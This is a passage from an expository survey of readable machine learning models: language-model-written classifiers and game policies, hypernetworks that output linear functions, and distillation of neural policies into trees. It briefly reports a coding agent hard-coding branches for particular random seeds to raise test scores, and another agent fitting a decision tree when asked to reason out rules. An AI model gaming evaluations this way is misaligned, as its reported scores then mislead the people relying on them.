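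The gap is much larger on text. With 750 training examples from five collections of reviews and spam, CLIPPER's error was 14.8% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%. SLIPPER can only test whether a word occurs, while CLIPPER's rules can search the raw text for patterns. When Kumar and colleagues restricted CLIPPER to the same word tests, its error was still only 16.4%. The language model may have seen these collections in training, since they are old and public. On a collection whose labels appeared after the model's training cutoff, CLIPPER with raw text again beat SLIPPER, with an error of 6.9% against 8.4%. With word tests only, CLIPPER did better than SLIPPER when there were few examples but slightly worse with 750, when its error was 9.0%.

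The loop matters as much as the language model. At 1,200 training examples, the version that adds one rule per round had an average error of 22.4%, compared with 24.8% when the same model wrote a complete classifier in one go from 100 examples. With other language models, including a small open one, the error stayed within a range of 1.5 points. A learning run with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs about four cents.

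The rule sets are mostly short. Across the CLIPPER variants, the median ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 rules, although one variant produced between 1 and 74 rules at the largest training size. SLIPPER's sets are similar in size or somewhat smaller. The number of rules understates the effort of reading a set, because each rule can have several conditions and the reader has to add up the votes.

Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general coding agents, and found that it was impossible to tell from the finished rules alone whether the language model had reasoned its way to them or used an older algorithm. In 10 of 24 runs, a model called Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex, installed standard machine learning software. In one of these runs it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree's splits into a list of if-then statements. The instructions had restricted only the form of the answer. When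 the researchers also ruled out existing learning algorithms, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. For a bank that just wants a readable rule, a decision tree is a good source, and arguably a better one than the language model's own reasoning.

### Breakout, revision by revision

A language model can learn more from a policy's failures than from a classifier's, because a failed episode shows how things went wrong. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) describes using a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises programs over many steps) to write game-playing policies. Weng maintains software for running game environments and wanted test players that take little compute and need no neural network. The agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.4, edited the policy along with its tests, logs and notes. Weng calls this process *heuristic learning*.

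In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The highest possible score is 864. The agent worked out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory store the positions of the ball and the paddle, then wrote a policy that predicts where the ball will land. For example, if the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle, falling at 3 pixels per step and moving right at 2, it will land in 20 steps, 40 pixels further right. If the ball would hit a side wall first, the code reflects the predicted path.

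| Score | Main change in the code |
|---|---|
| 99 | First version of the landing prediction |
| 387 | No deliberate off-centre aim |
| 507 | Aims off-centre when the ball has hit no brick for a long time |
| 839 | For fast, low balls, aims 3 steps ahead of the ball, not 6 |
| 864 | Late in the game, returns to the centre as the ball gets close |

At 387 points the paddle never missed, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that touched no more bricks. A person tuning the policy might have kept working on accuracy, which was already fine. The agent examined the video and the last few dozen steps, and found that the ball needed a nudge. In simplified form, the code that resulted from this and the last revision is:

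    if no reward for 1,024 steps:
        offset = +12, -12, +6 or -6 pixels, in rotation
    else:
        offset = 0
    if score >= 432:
        offset = offset × min(1, steps until landing / 8)
    target = predicted landing point + offset

A reader can work out when the paddle aims off-centre and by how much. Late in the game, with an offset of 12 pixels and the ball 4 steps away, the paddle aims 6 pixels from the landing point. The offset shrinks to zero as the ball arrives. Otherwise, it could pull the paddle away from the ball when only a few bricks remain.

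The final version scored 864 in each of three episodes. The commands that reproduce the intermediate scores each run only one episode, with the same random seed, so the size of each jump is less certain than the final score. The agent later replaced the memory readings with colour detectors that find the ball and paddle in the screen image. This version also reached 864, within 14,504 steps of play, not counting the earlier work of finding the strategy.

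Breakout suits written rules unusually well. To test the method more broadly, Weng ran it without human help on 57 Atari games, in 342 separate searches. On a scale where 1 is human level, the median score was 0.83, using the better input format for each game. Two standard neural baselines scored 0.80 and 0.98. The written policies did relatively well at Tennis and Bowling, while the neural policies did much better at Road Runner and Video Pinball.

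### Why two studies disagree about walking robots

In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) tested PromptPO, a more controlled version of the loop. The language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives code describing the observations, actions and reward, but nothing about how the environment responds to an action. In each round it writes ten policies, and the software runs them all. The model then receives the best one with its return and some statistics, comments on it in a few sentences, and writes new policies.

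PromptPO matched or beat the best of several reinforcement learning methods in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as much interaction. The 15 include ties in two randomly generated grid worlds that neither PromptPO nor the reinforcement learning methods solved. Its strongest results were on tasks such as dosing insulin and merging traffic, where it wrote rule-based policies that may draw on the language model's prior knowledge.

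All four losses came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy sets the turning force at each joint of a simulated body. In MuJoCo, PromptPO always wrote a *proportional controller*, which applies force in proportion to the distance from a target. For example, with a gain (the multiplier) of 5, a joint 0.2 radians short of its target angle gets a force of 1.0. The same kind of controller worked well for a robot arm whose actions specify where the hand should move. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill concluded that language models may struggle with fine-grained continuous control.

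Weng reports high scores on two of the tasks PromptPO lost, one of which is Ant, a four-legged body with eight joints. The agent's first policy moved the legs in a fixed rhythm and averaged 2,291. Adding steering corrections and a better-shaped rhythm raised the score to 3,162. The agent then searched widely over the numbers in the formula without reliable gain, and switched to a different method.

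The new policy plans ahead in its own copy of the MuJoCo simulator. At each step it starts from the action given by the rhythm and generates a few dozen random corrections to the next several actions. It simulates each corrected sequence and carries out only the first action of the best one, then observes the result and plans again. The first version with planning scored 3,636, and after further changes the policy averaged about 6,006 over five episodes. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, a policy of the same type averaged 11,837. Weng says both scores are in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning.

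Much of the disagreement is probably due to the simulator. PromptPO's walking policies had to compute the right forces from a formula, with no way to check the consequences, while Weng's could try out dozens of options in simulation before every step. Planning and the tuning that followed it raised the Ant score from about 3,200 to 6,000. PromptPO could write planners too. In the grid worlds, where the policy receives the layout, its policies used earlier attempts to estimate how the cells behave and then computed a route. But on the MuJoCo tasks it had no model of the physics to plan with. The studies also used different language models, and Weng's agent could watch videos and keep notes over many revisions. Nobody has run PromptPO with a simulator or Weng's agent without one under otherwise equal conditions, so it is uncertain how much of the difference is due to planning.

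Planning also makes the policy less transparent. A reader can follow the procedure that chooses an action but can't tell from the text which action it will choose, because that depends on the simulated outcomes. To find the decision boundary, the reader would have to run the simulator. The policy also needs an accurate simulator of its environment while it acts, which is feasible for a game but usually not for a real robot.

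### Controlling fluids without looking ahead

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) applied heuristic learning under stricter rules. Its 13 tasks involve steering a simulated fluid, for example by reducing the drag on a cylinder or damping waves in a liquid film. The agents could not use neural networks or copy the simulator to look ahead, which ruled out a planner like Weng's. The agents had the same number of simulation steps as the reinforcement learning methods. The best written controller beat the best neural one on 8 tasks, matched it on 2 and did worse on 3. This suggests a written controller can often do well without a planner, at least when a good feedback formula exists.

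The controller for the liquid film is a good example. Five jets try to flatten waves as the film flows past. From the flow sensors upstream of each jet, the controller computes four quantities: the mean deviation from normal flow, the slope, the bulge in the middle, and the deviation at the last sensor. It combines them and acts after a delay:

    shape = mean - 0.585 × slope + 0.922 × bulge - 0.228 × last
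    raw   = -0.348 × (shape 11 steps ago) × 0.95^j + 0.026
    jet   = 0.16 × raw + 0.84 × previous jet setting

Here j is the jet's number. The controller also limits the raw setting to between −1 and 1 and ignores very small values. If j is 0 and the shape was 0.5 eleven steps ago, the raw setting is about −0.148. A jet that was off moves to about −0.024, then gradually approaches −0.148 if the signal persists.

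Each part has an understandable purpose. The delay gives the wave time to travel from the sensors to the jet, and the last line prevents sudden changes. When Garnier and colleagues moved the controller to a version with ten jets, the agent kept the structure and changed only a few constants. For instance, it shortened the delay from 11 steps to 8 and reduced the factor 0.348 to 0.28. After about 500 episodes of adjustment, the controller beat the best neural controller there too.

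Other controllers from the same study are harder to read. One for the cylinder multiplies each sensor reading by its own fitted weight. The formula is explicit, but a reader can't learn much about the flow from the individual weights.

### Programs that compete with other programs

Games against opponents are harder because the best policy depends on what the other side does. A standard method starts with a set of policies and computes the mixture of them that is hardest for any policy in the set to beat. It then trains a new policy against that mixture, adds it to the set, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a set that starts with only "always rock" gains "always paper" and then "always scissors", after which the hardest mixture to beat plays all three equally. Each new policy is normally a neural network, but in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) a language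 model writes it as a program.

When a language model writes the decision function, its prompt can include the opponents' source code or a summary of it, an advantage that neural policies lack. Hennes and colleagues compared three ways of writing the new program. The model could write it once, revise it up to ten times while it was losing, or work inside AlphaEvolve. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly modifies programs in several separate populations, and high-scoring programs are more likely to be modified again.

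They tested the results in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs written by people, many of them for competitions. Perfectly random play can't lose on average, but it also can't exploit a predictable opponent.

| Player | Average return | Worst average loss to any one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, revised while losing | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Programs from AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
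| Neural policies from the standard method | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Language model choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 |

The written programs did far better than the neural policies, although the comparison covers only one neural baseline on one simple game. AlphaEvolve's programs were the hardest to exploit but won much less from weak opponents. The language model that chose every move itself had the highest average, but it has to run throughout the match and produces no policy that a person can read. Hennes and colleagues end up with a mixture of programs, so a reader has to understand several programs and how often each is used.

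*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more demanding test called AAArena. It uses 12 games from a programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 archived programs from past contests. A coding agent gets the rules, 128 practice matches against opponents it chooses, and 16 evaluations against the full ranking. The strongest of the seven agents, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, reached first place in 6 of the 12 games. No agent did so in the other six, which mostly have longer rules.

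The records show how individual edits changed the ranking. In Dorado, two players send heroes to mine gold and attack each other's base. The language model GLM-5.3's program started at rank 41. Heroes gain nothing extra by sharing a mine, so GLM-5.3 raised the program's penalty for sharing from 600 to 2,000 and stopped counting dead miners as occupying a mine. That version ranked 29th, and the next, which raised the penalty to 5,000, ranked 18th. The program rose to 14th after it began tracking which mines were open, and to 3rd after it began spending upgrades on just two heroes. The final version, which ranked second, let a single hero counterattack only after sustained aggression nearby.

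Two edits to the Dorado program, a roster of four heroes and unrestricted use of one ability, lowered it to ranks 46 and 43, and the agent went back to its best version. More attempts didn't always help either. Yang and colleagues tripled the budget for four games in which GLM-5.3 had done poorly, but two of the programs did not improve and none reached first place. In one of these games, Miracle, the agent reached rank 15 by studying matches between other players, compared with rank 26 from its own matches. This suggests that it had lacked ideas more than practice.

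The six first places would have been harder to win in a live contest against people who could respond. The agents could practise against the same programs that determined their final rank, and those programs could not adapt. The official result is also the best of up to 16 evaluations.

### Where written policies run into trouble

People gave up on many hand-written rule systems because each new rule fixed one case and broke another, until nobody dared to delete any. Weng argues that coding agents make such systems practical to maintain, but expects the same decay if an agent only adds rules and never simplifies them. Weng considers the number of lines a poor measure of the problem, since a 500-line program with separate parts and good tests can be easier to maintain than 80 lines in which every line affects every other. For the Atari games, Weng therefore instructed the agent to simplify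 the code after every new best score and check that the score held.

Code can also overfit to the episodes used to test it. For a first-person shooting game, Weng's agent wrote early policies that contained special branches for particular random seeds. The agent removed them, and the final version averaged 557 over ten seeds. A reader can spot a branch like this in the code. Subtler overfitting is harder to see, because a threshold of 1,024 steps that happens to suit the tested episodes looks like any other threshold, and detecting the problem requires running the policy on new episodes.

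The most extreme case is a policy for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that gives no reward until the player completes a long sequence of precise moves. In one of Weng's runs, the policy scored 400 points by carrying out a list of 86 actions, each lasting several steps, almost regardless of what was on the screen. The list is readable, but it barely qualifies as a decision function because the inputs hardly affect the output. The policy would probably fail if a monster arrived at a different time.

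A good score may also come from memorized training data. On a standard maze task, PromptPO reproduced the maze layout from the task's published documentation, although it had no internet access. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill then drew a new maze, and PromptPO still matched the best reinforcement learning method. The randomly generated grid worlds also guard against recall. Breakout and Ant do not, because researchers have published on both for years and GPT-5.4's training text may include working controllers for them. Recall is harmless for someone who needs a controller, but its possible role makes the Breakout and Ant results weaker evidence of how the loop would do on an unfamiliar problem.

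Weng considers perception the most serious limit. Colour thresholds are enough to find the ball in Breakout, and even the enemies in a simple shooting game. But Weng cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, with Python code alone. Nobody has found a short list of conditions on pixel values that separates photographs of dogs from those of wolves, and one probably doesn't exist.

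One response is to divide the work between readable rules and opaque neural networks. For robots, Weng proposes small neural networks that estimate where objects are, written rules that use those estimates to handle safety and recovery, and a language model that revises the rules from time to time. In NEXUS, readable rules choose among neural skills, which then carry out the decision, much as in Qiu and Zhu's programs for the hurdle runner.

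## Networks that output a different function for each input

Another way to combine neural networks with readable rules is to have a deep network take the input x and write the coefficients of a simple function, which then makes the decision:

f(x) = w(x)·x + w₀(x)

Here w(x)·x multiplies each input value by its coefficient and adds up the products, and w₀(x) is a constant term. This design computes new coefficients for each input, whereas an ordinary linear model uses the same ones for every input. The overall decision boundary can therefore curve, even though each decision comes from a short weighted sum. A network that outputs the parameters of another model is a *hypernetwork*.

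### Letting a satellite image choose the rule

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, split the input into two parts. The network receives the context c, which can be something unreadable, such as an image. The linear function receives the attributes x, which a person can understand. One task was to classify groups of households in Uganda as poor or not poor. The context was satellite images, and the attributes were 65 survey variables, such as the reliability of the water source.

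The network cannot write any coefficients it likes. It mixes 16 linear models from a shared dictionary:

θ(c) = α₁(c)θ₁ + α₂(c)θ₂ + … + α₁₆(c)θ₁₆

The mixing weights α are never negative and add up to 1, so for any image, each coefficient stays between its lowest and highest values in the dictionary. Suppose an unreliable water source has a coefficient of 1.0 in a rural model and 0.2 in an urban one (illustrative numbers). If the network uses the image to give these models weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the coefficient for these households is 0.92.

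Training adjusts the network and the dictionary together to minimise

−(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ(cᵢ))

where P is the probability that the linear function gives to the correct answer yᵢ. A small extra penalty keeps most coefficients near zero.

After training, the network relied on just two of the 16 models, mostly one for urban areas and the other for rural areas. Its accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 75.7% for a single linear model of the survey variables and 77.4% for a neural network that used both kinds of input. The test set had only 142 household groups, so its lead over the neural network amounts to about six groups.

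The network can also produce meaningless coefficients without losing accuracy. If the image alone is enough to determine the answer, the network can output one set of coefficients for every "poor" case and another for every "not poor" case. The function then returns the right answer regardless of the survey data. On a standard set of object photographs, a linear model of simple image features had an error of 48.6%, while the contextual version had 9.2%, about the same as a conventional image network. With a gap that large, most of the contextual version's accuracy probably comes from the context network.

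As a remedy, Al-Shedivat and colleagues proposed rewarding the network during training if the answer stays uncertain to someone who knows the coefficients but not the attributes. They measured this uncertainty at 0.77 and 0.72 for the two Uganda models, on a scale where 1 is a coin toss, so the survey answers did matter in those models.

Because the linear function makes the decision, poor attributes make the network less accurate. When the researchers added noise to the attributes, the network's error rose. By comparison, LIME, which describes a trained network by fitting a linear function to its outputs around one input, still matched that network's outputs almost perfectly even when the attributes were nearly pure noise.

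### One output, many possible coefficients

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, dropped the split between context and attributes. The same input values go to the deep network and to the linear function it writes. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

where λ sets how strongly training favours small coefficients. The stated coefficients are exact in one sense, because multiplying them by the input values and adding the constant gives the network's actual output. But they need not show what would happen if an input value changed, because the network would then write new coefficients.

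For example, suppose a network has learned y = x₁·x₂ perfectly and the input is (2, 3), so the output must be 6. The network could output the coefficients (3, 0), since 3 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 6, or the coefficients (0, 2). The table shows what a reader would predict from these two functions and two others if the input values rose.

| Coefficients and constant | Output at (2, 3) | If x₁ rises to 3 | If x₂ rises to 4 | If both rise |
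|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), constant 0 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| (0, 2), constant 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| (0, 0), constant 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 2), constant −6 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Correct answer, x₁·x₂ | 6 | 9 | 8 | 12 |

Suppose a network outputs the coefficients of a linear function of x₁ and x₂, and the target is x₁x₂. The network would make no errors if it always output (x₂, 0) or always output (0, x₁). When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, these coefficients are (3, 0) and (0, 2). A reader would conclude from the first pair that only x₁ matters, and from the second that only x₂ does. Both solutions are equally accurate, so training for accuracy does not determine which one the network learns.

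The penalty on coefficient size favors some coefficients over others, but by the wrong criterion. At (2, 3), the penalty is 2λ for (0, 2), 3λ for (3, 0) and at least 5λ for (3, 2). The coefficients (0, 2) have the smallest penalty only because the larger input value needs the smaller coefficient, and they wrongly give x₁ no effect. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) describes this design in general as "severely underdetermined".

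Contextual explanation networks avoid the problem when the context is separate from the attributes. If a household's survey answers change but the satellite image doesn't, the coefficients stay the same, so they correctly predict the new output. This fails if the attributes come from the image, because then they can't change unless the image does.

### Matching the local slope

The function with coefficients (3, 2) and constant −6 does best in the table because its coefficients equal the slope of x₁·x₂ at this point. When x₂ is 3, each unit of x₁ adds 3 to the product, and when x₁ is 2, each unit of x₂ adds 2. The weighted sum is 12, so the constant must be −6 for the output to equal the product, 6. This function gives the exact product when only one input changes, but is slightly wrong when both change, because changing one input changes the slope for the other.

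Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built this requirement into training. For raw input values, their objective is

prediction error + λ × ‖∇f(x) − w(x)‖

where ∇f(x) is the slope of the whole network's output at x, including the effect of any change in the coefficients. The second term is the *stability penalty*. At (2, 3) it is 2λ for a network that always writes (x₂, 0), because the coefficients miss the slope of 2 for x₂. It is 3λ for a network that always writes (0, x₁), and zero for one that writes (x₂, x₁) with constant −x₁·x₂.

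When x changes, the output can change because the stated coefficients multiply different input values and because the network produces new coefficients. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) separates these effects for a related method. For the network that always produces the coefficients (x₂, 0), raising x₂ from 3 to 4 has no effect through the stated coefficients (3, 0). But the coefficients become (4, 0), and the output becomes 8. The whole effect of x₂ comes from this change in the coefficients, which a reader of (3, 0) cannot see. If the network instead produces the coefficients (3, 2) and the constant −6, the same change in x₂ leads it to produce (4, 2) and −8. The old and new functions both give 8 at the new point, so a reader of the old function would predict the output correctly.

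For images, a self-explaining network first converts the pixels into a few *concepts*, such as the presence of a diagonal stroke, and applies the coefficients to those. The coefficients are therefore only as easy to interpret as the concepts. The objective also gains a third term, which penalises concepts that don't keep enough information to reconstruct the image.

Even an exact slope may hold only over a short distance. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a ReLU network has a fixed slope within each region of inputs. In the three-unit network that Orfanos and Lelis converted into a tree, the output near (0.5, −0.5) is 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84. With x₁ held at 0.5, another unit switches on once x₂ rises above −0.35, and the coefficient of x₂ changes from −0.12 to −4.92. A reader who sees only the first formula would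 conclude that x₂ has little effect.

A stability penalty discourages such jumps but cannot rule them out. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* notes that a deep network's slope can fluctuate rapidly over tiny distances, so it proposes a penalty that does not depend on the slope at a single point. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) instead limits the effect of each input value by mixing a fixed set of curves, so the effect stays between the lowest and highest curves even for inputs unlike any in the training data.

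### Accuracy and explanation tests

The stability penalty seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on simple tasks. On handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured 99.1% accuracy without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one they tried. On criminal reoffending data, their network reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for a linear classifier. The penalty also made the coefficients more consistent between two people whose records differed only in race. Across several data sets, the coefficients changed less between similar inputs than explanations from LIME or SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did. Stable coefficients can still be wrong, though, since a network that output the same ones for every input would be perfectly stable.

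Kadra and colleagues tested mesomorphic networks on 35 classification data sets. The networks' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary neural network with the same architecture or that of CatBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees. They did significantly better than single decision trees and linear classifiers. On a set of census data, producing the coefficients took 0.02 seconds, while SHAP took 565 seconds to explain the ordinary network.

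The evidence that the coefficients are good explanations is weaker. One test used two interlocking half-moons of points, which the network as a whole classified perfectly. For each point, the researchers used the line the network output to classify nearby points from both classes. The line correctly classified 84% of the neighbours in the smallest group and 77% in the largest.

A second test used artificial data with a known structure. It measured how well each input's stated contribution matched the effect of removing that input, with 1 as the best score.

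| Method | Linear data | Piecewise data | Non-linear data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesomorphic network | 0.987 | 0.841 | 0.621 |
| LIME | 0.882 | 0.929 | 0.796 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.970 |

The mesomorphic network was best on linear data, where the same coefficients suit every input, and fell well behind on non-linear data. Coefficients that don't follow the local slope would produce this pattern. The network did better on some other measures, and over all 15 combinations of measure and data set it had as many wins as Kernel SHAP, a variant of SHAP. The comparison is imperfect because LIME and SHAP were explaining a different network.

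Shapley values don't settle the x₁·x₂ example either. With a baseline of (0, 0), they credit each input with 3. These credits add up to the output of 6, a property that *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) calls anchoring, but setting either input to zero would reduce the output by the full 6.

*HyConEx* (2025) addresses more directly how an input would have to change to get a different decision. Its hypernetwork outputs both a classifier and *counterfactuals*, which are altered versions of the input meant to get that different decision. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on it. On one simple data set, all the counterfactuals changed the decision, and producing them took 0.004 seconds, compared with more than 2,000 seconds for two older methods. However, the older methods found smaller changes, which matters to someone who wants to know the least they would have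 to do.

The same design can serve as a policy. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) trains a self-explaining network to allocate capacity in a mobile network, with one set of coefficients for each possible action and the same stability penalty. Understanding the whole policy is harder than understanding a single decision. In Mountain Car, a climb of 120 steps would produce 120 functions, and the simple rule "push in the direction of motion" might not appear in any of them.

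### Reading a whole data set and writing one function

A hypernetwork can also take a complete table of training examples and output a single function for all later inputs. Mueller, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *GAMformer*, did this for additive models, which add up one curve per input value:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

GAMformer divides the range of each input into 64 bins and outputs one number per bin. To classify a new person, the software looks up one number for each input and adds them. If a patient's age contributed 0.8 and their heart rate −0.3, the score would be 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 62%.

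The network learns to output such curves by training on artificial tables. For each table, it receives some of the rows with their answers and outputs the curves, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the curves' prediction error on the remaining rows. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network outputs the curves for a new table in one pass.

On real data sets of up to 2,000 rows, GAMformer ranked ahead of Explainable Boosting Machines, the leading conventional method for additive models. On California house prices, however, its typical error was about 18% higher. It also benefits little from tables more than twice as large as those it was trained on.

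Using the same additive function for every case limits what a model can express. In XOR, a standard test problem, the class depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so that x₁·x₂ is positive. No sum of a curve in x₁ and a curve in x₂ can represent this, and GAMformer scored 0.42 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Adding products of inputs as extra columns raised the score to 0.95 and made the interaction visible in the function. A network with per-input coefficients can handle XOR without an extra column by outputting the coefficients (x₂, 0), but a reader would then miss the role of x₂ because its coefficient is 0.

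The difficulty is choosing which pairs of features to add. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia et al., 2026) used a large pretrained network for tables to choose them and found that this consistently improved the additive models. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) tested additive models that include pairwise terms against more than 30 models and found them comparable to leading methods such as CatBoost.

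Other recent systems make different parts of the prediction process visible. *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, by Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, describes a model in which every prediction is a weighted average of the training examples' labels, so a reader can see which past cases counted and by how much. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, by Borges and Azevedo, describes a system that outputs approximate Shapley values along with each prediction, over 1,000 times faster than Kernel SHAP. Neither system gives the reader a short rule that covers all inputs.

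A single function for all inputs can also be opaque. Müller, Curino and Ramakrishnan (2025) trained MotherNet, a hypernetwork, in much the same way as GAMformer, but it outputs the weights of a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units. On 30 small data sets, these networks performed about as well as XGBoost, another strong tree-based method. MotherNet needed 0.14 seconds per data set, while XGBoost had an hour of tuning for each. The output is a fixed function that anyone can store and run, but it consists of thousands of numbers and is no more readable than an ordinarily trained network.

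### Networks simple enough to read

Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, tried to make the generated network readable. Their hypernetwork has a setting, β, that controls how much training favours simple weights over accuracy. The generated network had 48 hidden units, and its task was to add up the absolute values of 16 numbers.

By drawing the generated networks as diagrams, the researchers identified three algorithms. The "double-sided" algorithm uses two units per number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

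|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

They had expected this one. The most common was the "pudding" algorithm, which uses a less obvious identity:

|x| = 2 × ReLU(x) − x

For x = −3, this gives 0 + 3 = 3, and for x = 3, 6 − 3 = 3. One shared unit can handle the "− x" part for all the numbers, so 17 hidden units are enough in principle, compared with 32 for the double-sided algorithm. The "convexity" algorithm only approximates the answer by adding up many randomly oriented curves. It always appeared first in training and often remained when β was high.

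A network trained in the ordinary way was more accurate than the generated ones, but its weights were so hard to interpret that the researchers could only offer a hypothesis about how it works. The experiment shows that a preference for simplicity can make a network's weights readable while making the network somewhat less accurate. However, it covers only one arithmetic task, and people still had to work out each algorithm from the diagrams.

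### How far an edit reaches

In a self-explaining or mesomorphic network, an edit to the coefficients applies to only one input. Suppose a reader decides that the coefficient of x₁ at (2, 3) should be 4 instead of 3. With coefficients (4, 2) and constant −6, the output rises from 6 to 8. But if the next input is (2, 3.01), the network generates new coefficients without the edit, and the output is 6.02. A lasting correction requires retraining the network or adding a written exception that specifies which inputs it covers.

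Edits to the dictionary of a contextual explanation network last, but their effect varies by input. If someone lowers the rural model's coefficient for an unreliable water source from 1.0 to 0.5, the coefficient in a household's combined function falls by 0.45 if the household's image gives the rural model a weight of 0.9, and by 0.05 if the weight is 0.1. The editor has to run the opaque network on the images to find out each household's weight. *Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression* (2026) describes a simpler case in which a single input value selects one of several linear functions. An editor can then tell which inputs an edit affects from the range of values in which each function applies.

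Users can edit GAMformer's curves, and it is clear which inputs each edit affects. On intensive care data, its curve for a measure of lung function showed a sharp drop in the risk of death near a value of 325, probably because someone had filled in missing measurements with the average, and doctors tend not to order the test for healthier patients. A hospital could flatten the dip, and the change would apply to every later patient whose value falls in that range. If the hospital ran GAMformer again on new data, however, it would get new curves and have to repeat the edit.

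## Copying a trained policy into an explicit function

In *distillation*, one model (the copy) learns to reproduce the decisions of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is a neural policy that already works, and the copy is a readable function. This avoids much of the difficulty of learning a written function from reward, because the teacher provides a target decision for every input, while a return is one number for a whole episode and doesn't show which decisions were good. Standard software that fits trees or formulas to labelled examples can then handle most of the training.

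### Why the copy has to act

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the teacher in the environment and record each input with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree, formula or program to these examples.
3. Let the copy act, and record the inputs it meets.
4. Run the teacher on those inputs to find out what it would have done there.
5. Add the new examples to the old ones, refit the copy, and go back to step 3.

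Researchers call the first two steps *behavioural cloning* and the full loop *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation.

Suppose a teacher always keeps a car within 20 cm of the middle of its lane. The recordings then contain no example of a car that is a metre too far left. If the copy steers slightly too far left at each step, the car drifts out of the recorded range, where the copy was not fitted to any examples. A tree would probably apply its rule for "20 cm too far left", which may correct the steering too weakly. The copy could match the teacher on 99% of the recorded inputs and still drive off the road. Step 4 adds the missing examples, such as steering hard right when the car is a metre too far left.

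The loop needs a teacher that can label any input on request and an environment where a bad copy can act without doing damage. These are usually a neural network and a simulator.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

A small tree cannot match a large network everywhere, so the fitting procedure has to determine which mistakes the tree makes. DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each state s a weight:

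weight(s) = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a)

V(s) is the teacher's expected return from s, and Q(s, a) is its expected return from s if the first action is a. The weight is therefore the largest drop in expected return that a single wrong action could cause.

For example, suppose that in CartPole the pole is nearly upright, and the teacher predicts 190 more steps after a push to the left and 188 after a push to the right. The weight is the difference, 2. In another state, the pole is about to fall to the right. A push to the right would lead to 150 more steps, while a push to the left would end the episode after 3, so the weight is 147. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it draws a new training set from the collected examples in proportion to their weights. The second state is about 74 times as likely to be drawn as the first. After the last round, VIPER returns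 the best tree from any round.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weights by proving that the return the copy loses compared with the teacher equals the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, copy's action) over the states the copy visits. They also construct a task with T steps where choosing the copy with the fewest disagreements gives the wrong one. The policy "always left" disagrees with the teacher in only a small share of states, which shrinks as T grows, but it collects no reward, while "always right" collects almost all of the reward despite disagreeing in a large share of states.

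Bastani and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return a copy can lose, but the proof requires a kind of loss function that trees don't have, so for trees the method is a heuristic motivated by the theory. In their tests, the trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's and played perfectly on CartPole, on a toy version of the video game Pong, and on Atari Pong with ball and paddle positions as inputs. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, which can still be far too many to read, but the researchers mainly wanted trees that software could prove things about.

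*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. A more basic limit is that some teachers cannot be copied well by any small tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when a tree approximates the teacher poorly, the resulting policy also performs poorly. The teacher may rely on a strategy that only a network can carry out, when a different strategy would have suited a tree better.

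### Pricing each wrong action separately

VIPER's weight depends on the worst action available, even if the copy would never choose it. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, use the cost of each action instead. The *advantage* of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

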